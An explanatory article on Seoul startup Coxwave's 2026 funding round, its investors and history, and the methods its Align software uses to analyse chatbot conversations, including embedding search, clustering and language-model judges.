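# Coxwave's $5 million Pre-Series A round and its AI reliability tools

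## The January 2026 funding round

Coxwave, a Seoul software company founded in 2021, announced in January 2026 that it had raised $5 million in a Pre-Series A round, a stage between initial "seed" funding and a larger Series A. It said this brought its total funding to $8.6 million. Its main product, Align, analyses people's conversations with chatbots and other AI products. The company said it would use the new money to extend Align to AI agents, which carry out tasks as well as answering questions, and to expand a consulting business that helps other organisations adopt AI.

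The Korean announcement came on 14 January, according to Venture Square's *Coxwave Secures 7 Billion Won in Investment*. An English press release followed on 15 January, and its text appears unedited in The Week's *Coxwave Secures 5M Pre-Series A Funding to Advance AI Reliability and Governance* (2026). L&S Venture Capital led the round. KB Investment, which had backed Coxwave's seed round two years earlier, invested again. Hyundai Venture Investment, Hyundai Motor's ZER01NE Ventures and KDB Capital invested for the first time.

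### The investors and the terms

L&S is a venture capital firm, which means it pools money in funds and buys shares in young companies, hoping to sell them later at a profit. Waveup's *L&S Venture Capital*, a profile for startups looking for investors, dates the firm to 2006 and says it manages about 501.8 billion Korean won (KRW). It usually invests $1 million to $5 million in a Series A. Coxwave's round was KRW 7 billion, so even if L&S had supplied all of it, the deal would have used about 1.4% of the money the firm manages. Besides AI, its fields include semiconductors, materials and medical devices, according to TeaserClub's *L&S Venture Capital*.

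KB Investment is the venture capital arm of the banking group KB Financial Group, which owns all of its shares, according to The Asia Business Daily. Hyundai Venture Investment is also a venture capital firm and has operated since 1997.

ZER01NE Ventures is a corporate investor with partly strategic aims, as Hyundai Motor Group wants the startups it backs to work with its own businesses. When Hyundai Motor Group (2025) announced the third ZER01NE fund, worth KRW 125 billion, it named AI, robotics and cybersecurity among the target areas and said ten group affiliates were supporting the fund. The first two funds had invested in more than 105 startups, which led to over 200 collaborations within the group. The second fund stopped making investments in January 2025, so the money for Coxwave probably came from the third. Neither company has confirmed this or announced a project in which Hyundai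 Motor would use Align.

KDB Capital is mainly a lender and leasing company, but it also makes venture investments, according to TeaserClub's *KDB Capital*. It is a subsidiary of Korea Development Bank, which the Korean government owns outright, according to *Beyond Investment*, an article from the Japanese stock exchange group JPX. Some of Coxwave's backing therefore comes indirectly from the state. All five investors are Korean, although the press release lists global market potential among their reasons for investing.

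Coxwave did not disclose a valuation, how much each investor paid, what share of the company they received, or whether any of them took a board seat. The valuation sets the share price, and therefore how much of the company the investors' money buys. For example, $5 million would buy 20% of a company worth $25 million after the investment, or 10% of one worth $50 million.

I amsterdam's *Coxwave*, a page on Amsterdam's startup map, lists a valuation of $14–21 million for January 2024 and labels it an estimate by Dealroom, a company database. The range is exactly four to six times the $3.5 million in funding that Dealroom records for Coxwave that month. It seems to come from a rule of thumb that new investors buy between a sixth and a quarter of a company. The same multiples would give $20–30 million for the 2026 round, but that would be a guess based on typical deals rather than on any information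 about this one.

### What a Pre-Series A round is

Startups usually raise money in stages. Seed money pays for building a first product and looking for customers. A Series A pays for growth and normally comes once a company can show that customers want its product. Many companies run short of money between the two, when they have a working product and some customers but too little revenue to persuade Series A investors. A Pre-Series A round is meant to fund them until they can raise a Series A.

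In November 2026, AIcLude, another Seoul company that builds AI agents, was raising Pre-Series A money after a four-month trial of AI avatars in two Japanese telecom shops. Jun (2026) reported in *AIcLude builds AI agents for everyday business tasks* that the company hoped to turn its trials into paid contracts and generate revenue in 2027. Coxwave was further along, since it already had paying clients, but it too was raising money to move into something new.

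The Pre-Series A label is common in Korea. Startup Recipe's *2026년 6월 22-26일 주간 투자 동향* (2026), a weekly survey of Korean startup investment, counted 22 companies that raised money in one week of June 2026. Four of them (18.2%) raised Pre-Series A rounds, compared with three for Series A and two for seed. One week is a small sample, but the survey shows that Korean trackers treat Pre-Series A as a separate stage. International databases often have no such category. StartupIntros (2026) lists Coxwave's round under "Seed Plus", and Preqin's *Coxwave Co., Ltd* still classes the company as "Angel & Seed" while describing the round as Pre-Series A in its text.

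### Reconciling the figures

Published amounts for the round differ. WowTale, a Korean startup news site, reported KRW 7 billion, which it converted to $4.8 million, and total funding of KRW 12.5 billion, or $8.5 million. Coxwave's English release lists $5 million for the round and $8.6 million in total, with no amounts in won. The dollar figures for the January 2024 seed round, which raised KRW 4.5 billion, differ more. Platum reported about $3.4 million in *COXWAVE, operator of AI product analytics platform, Raises $3.4 million*, and WowTale reported $3.8 million in *Coxwave Secures $3.8M Seed Investment for AI Innovation and Global Expansion* (2024).

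| Amount | In won | In dollars | Source of the dollar figure | Won per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 round | 7 billion | 4.8 million | WowTale | 1,458 |
| 2026 round | 7 billion | 5 million | Coxwave's release | 1,400 |
| Total | 12.5 billion | 8.5 million | WowTale | 1,471 |
| Total | 12.5 billion | 8.6 million | Coxwave's release | 1,453 |
| 2024 seed round | 4.5 billion | 3.4 million | Platum | 1,324 |
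| 2024 seed round | 4.5 billion | 3.8 million | WowTale | 1,184 |

The won and dollar figures from 2026 describe the same sums. At 1,460 won to the dollar, KRW 7 billion is $4.79 million, which rounds to $4.8 million, or to $5 million at the nearest million. KRW 12.5 billion is $8.56 million, which becomes $8.6 million if rounded and $8.5 million if the last digit is dropped. The won amounts are better to use because the headline figure of $5 million is rounded up from $4.8 million.

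In won, though, the announced rounds of KRW 7 billion and KRW 4.5 billion add up to KRW 1 billion less than the KRW 12.5 billion total. The gap is easy to miss in dollars, because subtracting $5 million from $8.6 million leaves $3.6 million, close to what the press reported for the seed round alone. StartupIntros appears to have missed it, since it lists two rounds and a total of $8.4 million, the sum of $5 million and Platum's figure of $3.4 million.

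The missing KRW 1 billion most likely came from an earlier, smaller investment. Dealroom's data on the I amsterdam page include an $800,000 seed round in September 2021, a few months after Coxwave started, with no investors named. The won then traded at a little under 1,200 to the dollar, so the round was worth about KRW 950 million, which is close to the missing amount given that three rounded numbers were used to calculate it. One investor may have been the R&DB Foundation of Seoul National University. VCBacked's *Coxwave Align* (2024) lists it among the company's investors, but without a date or amount, and it appears in neither the 2024 nor the 2026 announcement. Coxwave has not published a breakdown of its total, and a later, unannounced investment would explain the difference equally well.

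The reports also use different names for one investor. WowTale and Venture Square list "Hyundai Technology Investment", while the English release lists Hyundai Venture Investment. *Korean Venture Capital_Hyundai Venture Investment Corporation*, a profile on the business networking site b2match, uses both names for the same company, with one website and one abbreviation, HVIC. The difference probably comes from translation, since the firm's Korean name literally means "Hyundai Technology Investment". The profile lists no connection with Hyundai Motor, so there is no reason to count HVIC and ZER01NE as a single backer.

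Other discrepancies look like plain mistakes. Venture Square's English text calls KDB Capital "KDB Daewoo Capital" and lists KB Investment as a new investor, although Platum had named it as a leader of the seed round. StartupIntros lists the lead investor as Jang Du-hyun, an "angel", which usually means someone who invests their own money, but Jang is an executive director at L&S. The same entry includes a firm called Future Play, which no report of the round mentions. The entry has five rows and the round had five investors, so Future Play probably replaced one of them.

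### Conversations, agents and traces

Coxwave's plans for the money depend on the difference between an AI product that only generates replies and one that takes actions. The following customer service example is hypothetical.

One example of a conversational AI product is an assistant on an online shop's website, which customers write to as they would to a shop clerk. The assistant runs on a language model, a program that has learned from a very large amount of text how to produce suitable replies. As long as the assistant only answers questions, all of its work is visible in the chat window.

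The shop then lets the assistant look up orders and pay refunds, which makes it an agent, meaning an AI system that pursues a task over several steps and can act through other software. The model cannot open the order database itself, so it writes a request in a fixed format, known as a tool call. The shop's software carries out the request and returns the result, which the model uses to determine its next step. AIcLude sells a similar platform, which Jun said connects a client's systems so that agents can retrieve information and perform tasks under rules the client defines.

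A customer opens the chat and asks whether the shop delivers on Saturdays. After the answer, the customer adds that a new kettle has arrived cracked and asks for a refund. The whole conversation is one session. It contains two runs, a run being one attempt by the agent at a task, from the request to the final answer. The first run needed no tools. The second goes like this:

1. The model asks the order database for the customer's recent purchases.
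2. The database returns a kettle at KRW 39,000 and a toaster at KRW 59,000.
3. The model asks the payment service to refund KRW 59,000.
4. The payment service confirms the refund.
5. The model tells the customer that the money is on its way.

A stored record of these steps, with the model's outputs, the tool calls and the results in order, is a trace.

The customer says thank you and leaves. The chat shows a polite exchange and a quick answer, but the agent has refunded the toaster instead of the kettle, and the shop has lost KRW 20,000. The error is visible only in the trace. An employee who reads the trace the next morning can do no more than try to get the money back. A guardrail, in this case a check placed between the model and the payment service, could have held up the refund before any money moved.

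### What Coxwave said the money was for

At the time of the round, Align worked on the conversation side of this divide. In the release, Coxwave described it as software for user analytics and evaluation that measures, for example, satisfaction with a conversation and patterns in how users interact with a product. Coxwave planned to move into "active AI agent governance", which here means setting rules for what a company's AI systems may do and making sure they follow them. The new version of Align would monitor agents' behaviour in real time, detect anomalies and "enable immediate intervention when issues arise".

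That last phrase could describe software that blocks a bad refund on its own, or an alert that prompts an employee to block it. An alert is far less useful if the payment goes through in under a second. The release uses the future tense for all of these functions. Coxwave gave no launch date, named no customer for them and did not explain how Align would get access to an agent's tool calls, which a tool for analysing chats does not need to see.

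The other use of the money was AX ("AI transformation") consulting, in which Coxwave helps organisations bring AI into their operations. It named PwC India, Meta, Microsoft and the Economic Times among its clients. Chief executive Joowon Kim presented the software and consulting businesses as equal parts of the company's goal. An additional software customer costs little to serve, while each additional consulting project takes up staff time. Coxwave did not say how much of the $5 million would go to each business.

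Nearly all of this comes from Coxwave. WowTale and Venture Square carry statements by Kim and Jang similar to those in the English release. Daily Research News Online's *Funds for Korean AI UX Specialist Coxwave* (2026) condenses the release and keeps much of its wording. None of these outlets quoted a customer or an outside expert. Their agreement is good evidence of what the company announced, but not of whether the software works.

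The same caution applies to the lead investor's reasons, which were published in the company's announcement and come from someone whose firm had just bought shares. Jang argued that businesses are starting to use agents for financial transactions, medical consultations and legal review, which creates urgent demand for ways to keep the agents reliable. Jang believed Coxwave could meet this demand because its analytics work had given it the technology and the data infrastructure. Jang also said that collaborations with Anthropic and NVIDIA had validated the technology. This is the weakest part of the case, because working with a well-known company is not a test of a product, and Jang cited no test results.

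It is also unclear how much Coxwave's experience with chats will help it with agents. Years of stored conversations may well help it recognise a frustrated customer, but they would not have helped it catch the toaster refund, which left no sign in the chat. The Korean reports are more open than the English release about how new this field was to the company. According to WowTale, the investors valued the data and technology Coxwave had built up in product analytics, and the growth potential of a market for verifying AI agents that the company "is now entering".

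## Coxwave from 2021 to its seed round in January 2024

Coxwave had changed its business before it turned to agents. Its first widely used products were an image editor called Hama and an image search engine called Enterpix. It sold both products to Sandoll, a Korean font company. In October 2023, it launched the analytics software now called Align. Three months later, it announced its seed round to fund the software's development.

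Coxwave started in May 2021, according to Dealroom, whose entry still has an older description of it as the maker of "Manta Engine", software for building AI. The reports of the seed round don't mention Manta Engine, so it probably never became much of a business. Employbl's *Align AI*, a page on a startup jobs site, lists Gijung Kim and Juyoung Jeong as the founders. Kim, who became chief executive, had been a machine learning researcher at Seoul National University's Data Mining Lab, according to a profile on the business content site The Juice.

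### Hama and Enterpix

Hama used AI to edit images, but news reports from the time of the seed round do not describe its features. Enterpix was a search engine for AI-generated images. *Enterpix Reviews*, a page on the software review site G2, describes a library of more than 30 million free images and a tool for making new ones. The tool used Stable Diffusion, a model that produces images from written descriptions, and had a "prompt enhancer" built on GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model. Prompt enhancers usually expand a short description, such as "a cat on a roof", into a longer one that gives the image model more to work with.

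Coxwave's best-known figure from this period is 1.3 million users. Platum gives that number for Hama alone, WowTale for Hama and Enterpix together. *Align AI*, an entry in a directory of AI tools that seems to repeat the company's own account, also counts both products. If Enterpix was small, the two versions hardly differ. None of the three sources explains what Coxwave counted as a user, which matters more than whether Enterpix is included. A free image editor can attract a million people who each try it once, a much smaller achievement than a million monthly users.

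### The sale to Sandoll

Sandoll designed Malgun Gothic and Nanum Gothic, two widely used Korean fonts, and runs a subscription font service for designers. It was already moving into images. Asia Economy's *Sandol, AI-Integrated Platform Value Up*, an article from January 2024 on a jump in Sandoll's share price, reports that a subsidiary had bought a stock content business and was working on AI image generation. An image editor and a library of AI pictures would have suited the same customers. The article does not mention Hama, Enterpix or Coxwave, though, which suggests that the purchase was not a large part of Sandoll's appeal to investors. (It does credit Sandoll's font service with 1.3 million subscribers, but that is a separate figure from Coxwave's.)

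Sources disagree about when the sale happened. Asia Economy's *AI Revolution (119) Coxwave*, an August 2024 interview with Kim, dates it to 2022. Venture Square's report on the 2026 funding round dates it to 2023. DBTA's *Coxwave Raises $3.5M to Debut its Product Analytics Platform, AlignAI*, which covers a round announced in January 2024, dates it to "this year". That wording probably comes from a text drafted in late 2023.

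The sale most likely took place in 2023. Stable Diffusion became publicly available only in August 2022, so a sale in 2022 would have left Coxwave about four months to add it to Enterpix and find a buyer. This is not conclusive, because Sandoll could have added the image generator after the purchase. Coxwave may also have sold the two products at different times, or signed a contract in one year and completed the sale in the next.

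Neither company seems to have announced a price. Dealroom estimates Coxwave's revenue at under $1 million in both 2022 and 2023, but that is little help in estimating the price, since a buyer might pay for the technology or users rather than current sales.

### Was it Korea's first exit?

Coxwave calls the deal an "exit", and Pulse 2.0 reported its claim that no other Korean company had managed one with a generative AI product before 2023. In startup finance, an exit is when founders and investors turn their shares into money, usually because another company buys the whole business or the shares start trading on a stock exchange. But Sandoll bought only two products, and Coxwave's shareholders kept their shares in the company, which continued without those products.

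An investor who owns 10% of a startup receives about KRW 100 million if a buyer pays KRW 1 billion for the whole company. If the buyer instead pays KRW 1 billion for one of its products, the money goes to the startup. The investor keeps the 10% stake but receives nothing unless the startup pays a dividend or buys back shares. "Product sale" would therefore be a more accurate term than "exit".

The claim to be first comes in several versions. Venture Square's English text calls the deal the "first sale of a generative AI product in Korea", which would include any paid subscription and is probably a loose translation. Kim's profile on The Juice says, more narrowly, that Coxwave was the first company in Korea to sell generative AI services to a company listed on KOSDAQ, the Korean stock market for smaller and technology firms. This version is more believable, because few Korean startups had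 a generative AI product to sell by 2023 and only some buyers are listed on KOSDAQ. But every version comes from Coxwave or repeats its account, and none compares the deal with other Korean acquisitions.

The directory entry also wrongly implies that Sandoll acquired the analytics software. FinSMEs (2024) lists only Hama and Enterpix as products Sandoll bought, and Coxwave later built its business on the analytics software.

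### Why Coxwave turned to analytics

Kim told Asia Economy that the idea came from running the two image products. The team had found it hard to see how people were using them and what they wanted improved. Kim concluded that AI products needed an equivalent of Google Analytics, which measures things like how long visitors stay on a web page and how often they buy. According to the directory entry, the team first built such a tool for internal use. Coxwave also wanted to help other companies steer their chatbots.

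Kim also saw a large market. Testing and quality control make up about 20–25% of the software market, according to an estimate in the interview. The same share of the generative AI market would be worth about KRW 40 trillion by 2030, assuming a total market of KRW 160–200 trillion. The figure also assumes that companies will spend the same share of their budgets on checking AI products as on checking ordinary software, and it includes many kinds of testing that Coxwave does not sell.

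The case for a new kind of analytics is that clicks and time on page reveal little about a chat. Kim's example was a shopper who tells an assistant, "I don't like the clothes you just recommended", and asks for checks instead of stripes. On an ordinary shopping site, that person might close the page for a striped shirt and tick a filter for checked ones. Each click has a fixed meaning, so software can count them to see how many shoppers rejected stripes. In a chat, the complaint and the new request arrive in one typed message, and a click counter records only that the shopper pressed "send". Time is just as ambiguous, because someone who spends ten minutes with an assistant may be enjoying it or may be asking the same question repeatedly.

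Coxwave also argued, in a blog post summarised in Plushcap's *Align AI vs. traditional product analytics tools* (2023), that owners of products built on language models have to find out afterwards what people used them for, because these products accept almost any request. Older chatbots followed fixed rules, so their designers knew in advance what users could do. Coxwave returned to the subject in a 2025 post about Amplitude, a well-known analytics product. Plushcap's *Why you can't analyze LLMs with Amplitude* lists the probabilistic nature of language models among the difficulties. The same question can get different answers, so a record that someone asked it does not show what they were told.

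The argument is convincing about what users want, but the older measures are still useful. Whether people come back the next week, or buy the shirt, can reveal a failure that doesn't show in a polite conversation. When Coxwave launched its software, one commenter who used Mixpanel, another conventional analytics product, expected the two to work well together. Coxwave may have come to agree, since it titled a 2025 post "Why LLM Success Requires Both Objective and Subjective Analytics".

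The company's history only partly supports the argument, because its image tools, Hama and Enterpix, were not mainly chatbots. Enterpix users typed descriptions in their own words, which present some of the same problems as chat messages. But a request for a picture is usually a line or two and has none of the back-and-forth that Align was built to analyse.

### The 2023 launch and the changes of name

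Kim launched the software as impaction.ai on 19 October 2023 on Product Hunt, a website where people post and vote for new products. Kim, who signed as "James", offered a live dashboard of conversations, plain-English search and an assistant called Columbus that answered questions about the data.

hunted.space's *Align AI (ex-impaction.ai)*, a page of launch statistics, records 206 votes and 149 comments and ranks the product fourth that day. Product Hunt's *Align AI (ex-impaction.ai)* (2023) ranks it third. Either was a good result, but in the funding announcement three months later Kim referred to "over one thousand votes on Product Hunt", about five times the recorded number. Kim may have meant followers, of which the product now has about 1,200. Votes and followers mostly measure curiosity among people who like trying new software, and neither shows that anyone paid for it.

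One commenter asked whether the company claimed rights over the chats customers uploaded, and whether it would train its own models on them. The commenter quoted a clause in the terms of service that gave the company ownership of "Submissions". The quoted clause covered questions and feedback about the service, so it probably did not apply to customers' chat data. The concern was still reasonable, because companies that use such a tool have to give an outside firm access to their users' conversations.

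Coxwave tried to reassure customers with SOC 2, an American auditing standard for how service companies protect data. The launch text described the product as compliant, but Plushcap's list dates a blog post announcing certification to 28 November 2023, more than five weeks later. The earlier statement may have referred to a first stage of the audit.

Coxwave soon dropped the name impaction.ai, and every report of the seed round in January 2024 uses Align AI. Plushcap lists company posts with "Align AI" in their titles from as early as 9 October 2023, ten days before the launch as impaction.ai, so Coxwave probably relabelled them later. By August 2025 the blog's author name had become Coxwave Align, which also appears in the 2026 funding release. G2's *Align AI* treats Align AI and Coxwave Align as one product, and there is no sign that either change of name came with a new product. The names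 cause some confusion in databases. Employbl, for example, lists Align AI as a company headquartered in San Jose, California, whereas FinSMEs places Coxwave in Seoul and San Francisco.

### The seed round

Coxwave's blog post about its seed round is dated 20 January 2024, and news sites covered the round at the end of the month. KB Investment, the payments company Danal and Seoul Techno Holdings invested KRW 4.5 billion. Platum describes all three as leading the round, but the title of a Coxwave post listed on Plushcap names KB Investment as the leader. Employbl adds a fourth investor, Seoul National University's R&DB Foundation. If Employbl is right, the foundation invested in this round, and the investors in the $800,000 round of 2021 remain unknown.

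Besides Platum's and WowTale's dollar figures, a third one of $3.5 million was in circulation. All three describe the same sum:

| Dollar figure | Source | Won per dollar | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| $3.4 million | Platum | 1,324 | Close to the exchange rate in late January 2024 |
| $3.5 million | FinSMEs, DBTA and Coxwave's blog | 1,286 | Close to the rate at the end of December 2023, or rounded up |
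| $3.8 million | WowTale | 1,184 | Probably a mistake, as the won had not been that strong since about the start of 2022 |

Coxwave planned to spend the money on research, hiring and expansion abroad. It presented the round as the product's American debut and described plans in a blog post for offices in Korea, the United States and India. KB Investment director Seunghwan Kim argued that conversational AI was changing how people interact with computers and that Coxwave's technology would be critical to it. The market was new, and the product had been on sale for only three months.

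### The first customers

Coxwave named six customers that it said it had signed up within a month of the launch. The four Korean customers were Wrtn, which runs an AI chatbot service; Fast Campus, which sells online courses; Klleon, which makes digital avatars; and Metabuddy, which WowTale misnames "Metabird". The other two, Collectiv AI and Hardware AI, were in Silicon Valley. Metabuddy's chief executive, Chanwoo Kim, wrote a case study, "Our chatbot is forgetting our users!", for Coxwave's blog. It is dated 20 October 2023, one day after the Product Hunt launch, so Metabuddy had probably been testing the software beforehand.

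Six customers in a month is quick for a new business product. However, Coxwave did not disclose whether or how much they paid, and young companies often give early users free access in return for feedback and permission to name them in announcements. Most of the six were also startups, which tend to try and drop new tools readily.

By August 2024 Coxwave's clients included larger and more cautious companies. Asia Economy named Samsung Fire & Marine Insurance and Meritz Fire & Marine Insurance as clients, and reported that Coxwave was about to sign a contract with one of the Big Four accounting firms. The insurers are better evidence of demand than the startups, because they handle sensitive customer data and have more to lose from a bad supplier. The third client named in the article, Danal, may well have found the software useful, but it had invested in Coxwave seven months earlier and so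 had a financial interest in its success.

### The change of chief executive

Gi Jung Kim, also written Gijung Kim and Kim Ki-jung, was chief executive at the time of the seed round and still in August 2024. By January 2026 the chief executive was Joowon Kim, whom Employbl does not list as a founder. Their shared surname is the most common in Korea and does not imply that they are related. The 2026 funding announcement does not give a date or reason for the change, or indicate whether Gi Jung Kim still works at the company.

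## How Align analyses conversations and estimates user satisfaction

Align takes in the conversations people have with an AI product, labels and scores them, and shows the results on a dashboard. Coxwave says on AWS Marketplace, Amazon's online shop for business software, that the labels and scores cover user engagement in each session, reply quality, signs of satisfaction, and topics. Whoever runs the product can then see, for example, how many users come back, how many get what they came for, and what leads a chatbot to hand a chat over to a human employee.

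Align receives conversations through a software development kit, ready-made code that a client's programmers add to their product. Align AI's Python kit runs on the client's servers rather than in the user's browser. Its compressed source code is under 15 kilobytes, so it probably does little more than collect data and send it to Coxwave for analysis.

Clients can search the stored sessions by typing a request that starts "find me conversations where...", according to Align AI's entry in the software directory SourceForge. They don't need SQL, a language for querying databases. Columbus, the assistant from the 2023 launch, also identifies trends, recommends conversations to read and suggests product improvements. The AWS description instead mentions an "Align Analytics Copilot", which is probably the same assistant.

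Align also evaluates the client's AI product. In 2024, Asia Economy reported that Align monitored chatbots for inappropriate or unexpected answers and checked whether their replies reflected the data their developers had retrained them on. Voice analysis was still planned at the time. By October 2025, Align measured satisfaction, trust and task completion in chat, email and voice conversations, according to the description of Eye On A.I.'s *#296 Yeop Lee* (2025), a podcast interview with Coxwave's head of product. Coxwave's product pages do not explain how to measure trust from a transcript.

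On AWS, Align costs $599 a month for one unit of a "Pro Plan". The page does not define a unit, so a large client would have to ask for its price. No buyer has reviewed Align there. Its five reviews on Product Hunt have a perfect average score, but they are too few to show much. Coxwave's product pages contain no accuracy figures.

Those pages also leave out the methods, but conversation analytics products tend to work in similar ways. The online shop that refunded the wrong appliance can serve as an example client.

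### Storing and searching sessions

The shop's server sends each message to the analytics software with labels for its author, time, session and user. Engineers using Langfuse, another tool for examining AI products, attach session and user identifiers to each trace so that their colleagues can replay whole conversations. The user identifier matters because people often give up on a chat and open a new one. Without it, the software would count a customer who left after a bad answer and returned ten minutes later with a similar question as two people.

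Searching these records by keyword is easy but unreliable. A manager who searches for "refund" will miss the customer who wrote "I want my money back". To search by meaning, the software uses an embedding model, a neural network that turns text into a vector, which is a list of numbers, often several hundred long. Developers train the model so that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. The software computes and stores a vector for each session, or for each passage of a long one.

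When the manager types "find me conversations where customers wanted a refund", the same model turns the request into a vector too. The software then compares it with the stored ones. The usual measure is cosine similarity:

cos(q, s) = (q · s) / (‖q‖ ‖s‖)

Here q is the vector of the request and s the vector of a session. To get q · s, the software multiplies each number in q by the number in the same position in s and adds up the products. ‖q‖ is the length of q, the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. The formula gives 1 if the two vectors point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions.

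A simplified example with two-number vectors shows the calculation. Suppose the request is (3, 4), a chat about a cracked kettle is (4, 3), and a chat about Saturday deliveries is (4, −3). All three vectors have a length of 5. The kettle chat scores (12 + 12) / 25 = 0.96 and the delivery chat scores (12 − 12) / 25 = 0, so the kettle chat comes first in the results. A chat with the vector (6, 8) would score the maximum of 1, even though its vector is twice as long as the request's, because the formula compares only directions.

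This kind of search ranks sessions but doesn't count matches. It always returns a top result, even if no customer asked for a refund, and no particular score separates the real matches from the rest. Embedding models can also place "I want a refund" close to "I don't want a refund" because they share a topic and nearly all their words. To count the customers who asked for refunds, a manager therefore needs another step, such as having a person or a language model read the top results and discard the wrong ones.

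### Grouping sessions by topic

Search works only if the manager knows what to look for. The software can group the vectors to find subjects nobody thought to search for. One common method, k-means clustering, starts with a chosen number of points, assigns each session to the nearest point, moves each point to the middle of its sessions, and repeats the last two steps until the groups stop changing. A language model can then read a few sessions from each group and name the group, for example "damaged on arrival".

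*Tidepool*, a Y Combinator launch note for another analytics product, describes clustering users' messages by their embeddings in this way. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2024) did the same in *WildFeedback*, a study of what people's reactions to ChatGPT reveal about their preferences. They sorted users' requests and preferences into 70 groups and took the 10 most typical examples from each, to avoid building a test around the tastes of a few unusual people. They had 540 examples left after removing duplicates and nonsensical tasks.

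The chosen number of groups affects what the manager sees. With five groups, conversations about cracked kettles might end up among "problems with orders", while with 500 they might be spread over a dozen groups, each too small to attract attention.

### Signs of satisfaction

Call centres measure customer satisfaction with surveys, which produce a customer satisfaction score, or CSAT. Cisco's *Overview of Auto CSAT* points out that few customers respond, and that those who do often had either a good or a bad experience. If 300 of the shop's 10,000 customers rate their chat and 150 give it a bad score, the shop knows of 150 unhappy customers, but the real number could be 200 or several thousand. Cisco sells software that predicts scores from the interactions themselves.

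Conversation analytics similarly looks for signs of satisfaction in what users write and do. A dissatisfied customer may complain openly or rephrase a question. The vectors used for search can help detect rephrasing, because a high cosine similarity between two consecutive customer messages suggests that the reply between them didn't help. This can mislead, though, because "Do you deliver on Saturdays?" and "Do you deliver on Sundays?" are very similar, and a customer may ask the second because the answer to the first was helpful.

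Users' behaviour also offers signs of how satisfied they are. Amplitude, whose analytics product Coxwave argued was unsuited to language models, now offers a kit for AI products that records when users ask for a new version of a reply, copy it, or abandon the chat. Abandonment is the hardest to interpret. A satisfied customer may leave without a word after reading that the shop delivers on Saturdays, but a customer who has lost patience may also leave silently. Their next actions can help distinguish them, for example if the satisfied customer places an order and the other phones the shop.

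### What WildFeedback found in 148,715 conversations

Shi and colleagues tested how much user satisfaction shows up in text. They used WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, and kept the 148,715 in which the user wrote more than once. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from May 2024, checked each message for nine signs of satisfaction, such as thanks, praise and humour, and nine of dissatisfaction, such as asking for a revision, complaining about missing detail and pointing out a factual error. The criteria came from an earlier method called SPUR, whose developers had GPT-4 identify what distinguished conversations that users had rated thumbs up from those rated thumbs down.

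GPT-4o detected dissatisfaction in 13,582 conversations (9.1%) and satisfaction in 5,447 (3.7%). Shi and colleagues report that about 12.8% contained feedback of either kind, which is the sum of the two percentages. Some conversations may be counted twice, since a user can complain first and say thank you later, so the true share could be a little lower.

At least 87% of the conversations therefore contained no sign either way, so the overall satisfaction figure depends mostly on how the software treats them. If it counts silence as satisfaction, 9% of these users were dissatisfied, but if it leaves out silent users, the figure rises to at least 71%. A client comparing two analytics products would need to know which method each one uses.

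The study also turned the complaints into 20,281 pairs of replies for training other models. For each complaint, GPT-4o summarised what the user seemed to want and wrote a better reply, which the researchers paired with the reply that had caused the complaint. After training on these pairs, Microsoft's small Phi 3 model won 34.9% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2, a test of how well models follow instructions, up from 24.3%. However, it reached 32.5% after training on similar pairs that involved no real user feedback, so most of the gain seems to have come from imitating GPT-4o and only a little from the complaints. With another model, Qwen 2, the pairs without user feedback gave slightly better results (40.6% against 39.4%).

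### Why people give poor feedback

In *Feedback by Design*, Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) investigated why users give chatbots so little useful feedback. They interviewed 16 people for half an hour each. Eleven had used AI for complex tasks, mostly at large technology companies and universities, and five used it for simpler things such as clothing advice and factual questions.

They identified four barriers:

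- Common ground: the chatbot loses track of the goal, and the user gives up trying to restore it. Ten of the 16 had experienced such a loss of context.
- Verifiability: the chatbot makes things up, and checking its answers takes effort that users often don't make.
- Communication: the chatbot rarely asks what the user meant, and users struggle to put the problem into words.
- Informativeness: the chatbot does too much or too little, and users respond with too little detail for it to correct itself.

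Eight participants just repeated or rephrased their request when something went wrong. One attributed this to "sheer laziness". Others started a new chat, switched to another AI product, or fixed a mediocre answer themselves. Four of the five inexperienced users did not know they could give feedback.

These habits suggest that analytics software will miss much of users' dissatisfaction. Rephrasing leaves a trace in the text, but someone who copies a poor answer and fixes it in a word processor looks the same in the data as someone who copied a good one. Someone who switches to a rival product appears only as an abandoned chat. The interviews show that people do these things, but 16 people are too few to establish how often, and most of them worked in places that were actively exploring AI.

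In a second study, 20 people each completed one task with ordinary ChatGPT and another with FeedbackGPT, a version with six features designed to lower the barriers to giving feedback. They gave more frequent and better feedback with FeedbackGPT. A company like the online shop may gain more from changing how its assistant asks for feedback than from better analysis of the feedback it already has.

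Sharma and colleagues also attribute a much lower feedback rate to WildFeedback, 3.89% (38,992 of 1.02 million conversations). The larger total probably includes conversations with only one user message, where people had no chance to react in writing. That would explain the lower percentage but not the higher count, since the 2024 paper reports at most about 19,000 conversations with feedback. The 12.8% figure is safer for conversations with several messages because it comes from the study itself.

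### Language-model judges

WildFeedback uses GPT-4o as a language-model judge. The software gives a judge the transcript, a list of criteria and a format for its answer. For the shop, the instructions might be: "Did the customer get what they asked for? Answer yes or no, and quote the message that shows it." Unlike a fixed list of complaint words, a judge can consider context, so it will usually recognise "great, another broken kettle" as sarcasm.

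The main attraction of automated analysis is the volume it can handle. Superhuman, a software company, wanted to grade about 500 of its AI assistant's conversations a day on several measures of quality, which is impractical for human reviewers. Even with a random sample of 500, a two-point change in the share of bad conversations from one day to the next may be due to chance. If 20% of all conversations are bad, a sample of that size will usually show between 16.5% and 23.5%.

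Shi and colleagues cite research showing that judges are biased towards longer answers and their own answers. When a judge compares two answers, their order can also affect the result. The shop could therefore raise its assistant's scores by making it wordier, without helping customers. Using the same model as both assistant and judge could also hide faults that another model would detect.

A judge may also have different priorities from the user. When Shi and colleagues asked GPT-4o to compare pairs of replies, it often preferred the ordinary reply to the one written to suit the user. With a checklist of what that user wanted, it did better, choosing the tailored reply more than 70% of the time when GPT-4o had written that reply. This result is somewhat circular, because GPT-4o had also written the summaries of users' preferences on which the checklist was based. Still, it suggests that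 asking a judge whether a customer who wanted a short answer got one is more useful than asking whether the reply was good.

### How well judges agree with people

Shi and colleagues checked GPT-4o's labels against those of human experts using Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that allows for chance:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of cases on which the two agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. GPT-4o scored 0.69 for satisfaction and 0.50 for dissatisfaction, which the researchers describe as similar to human performance.

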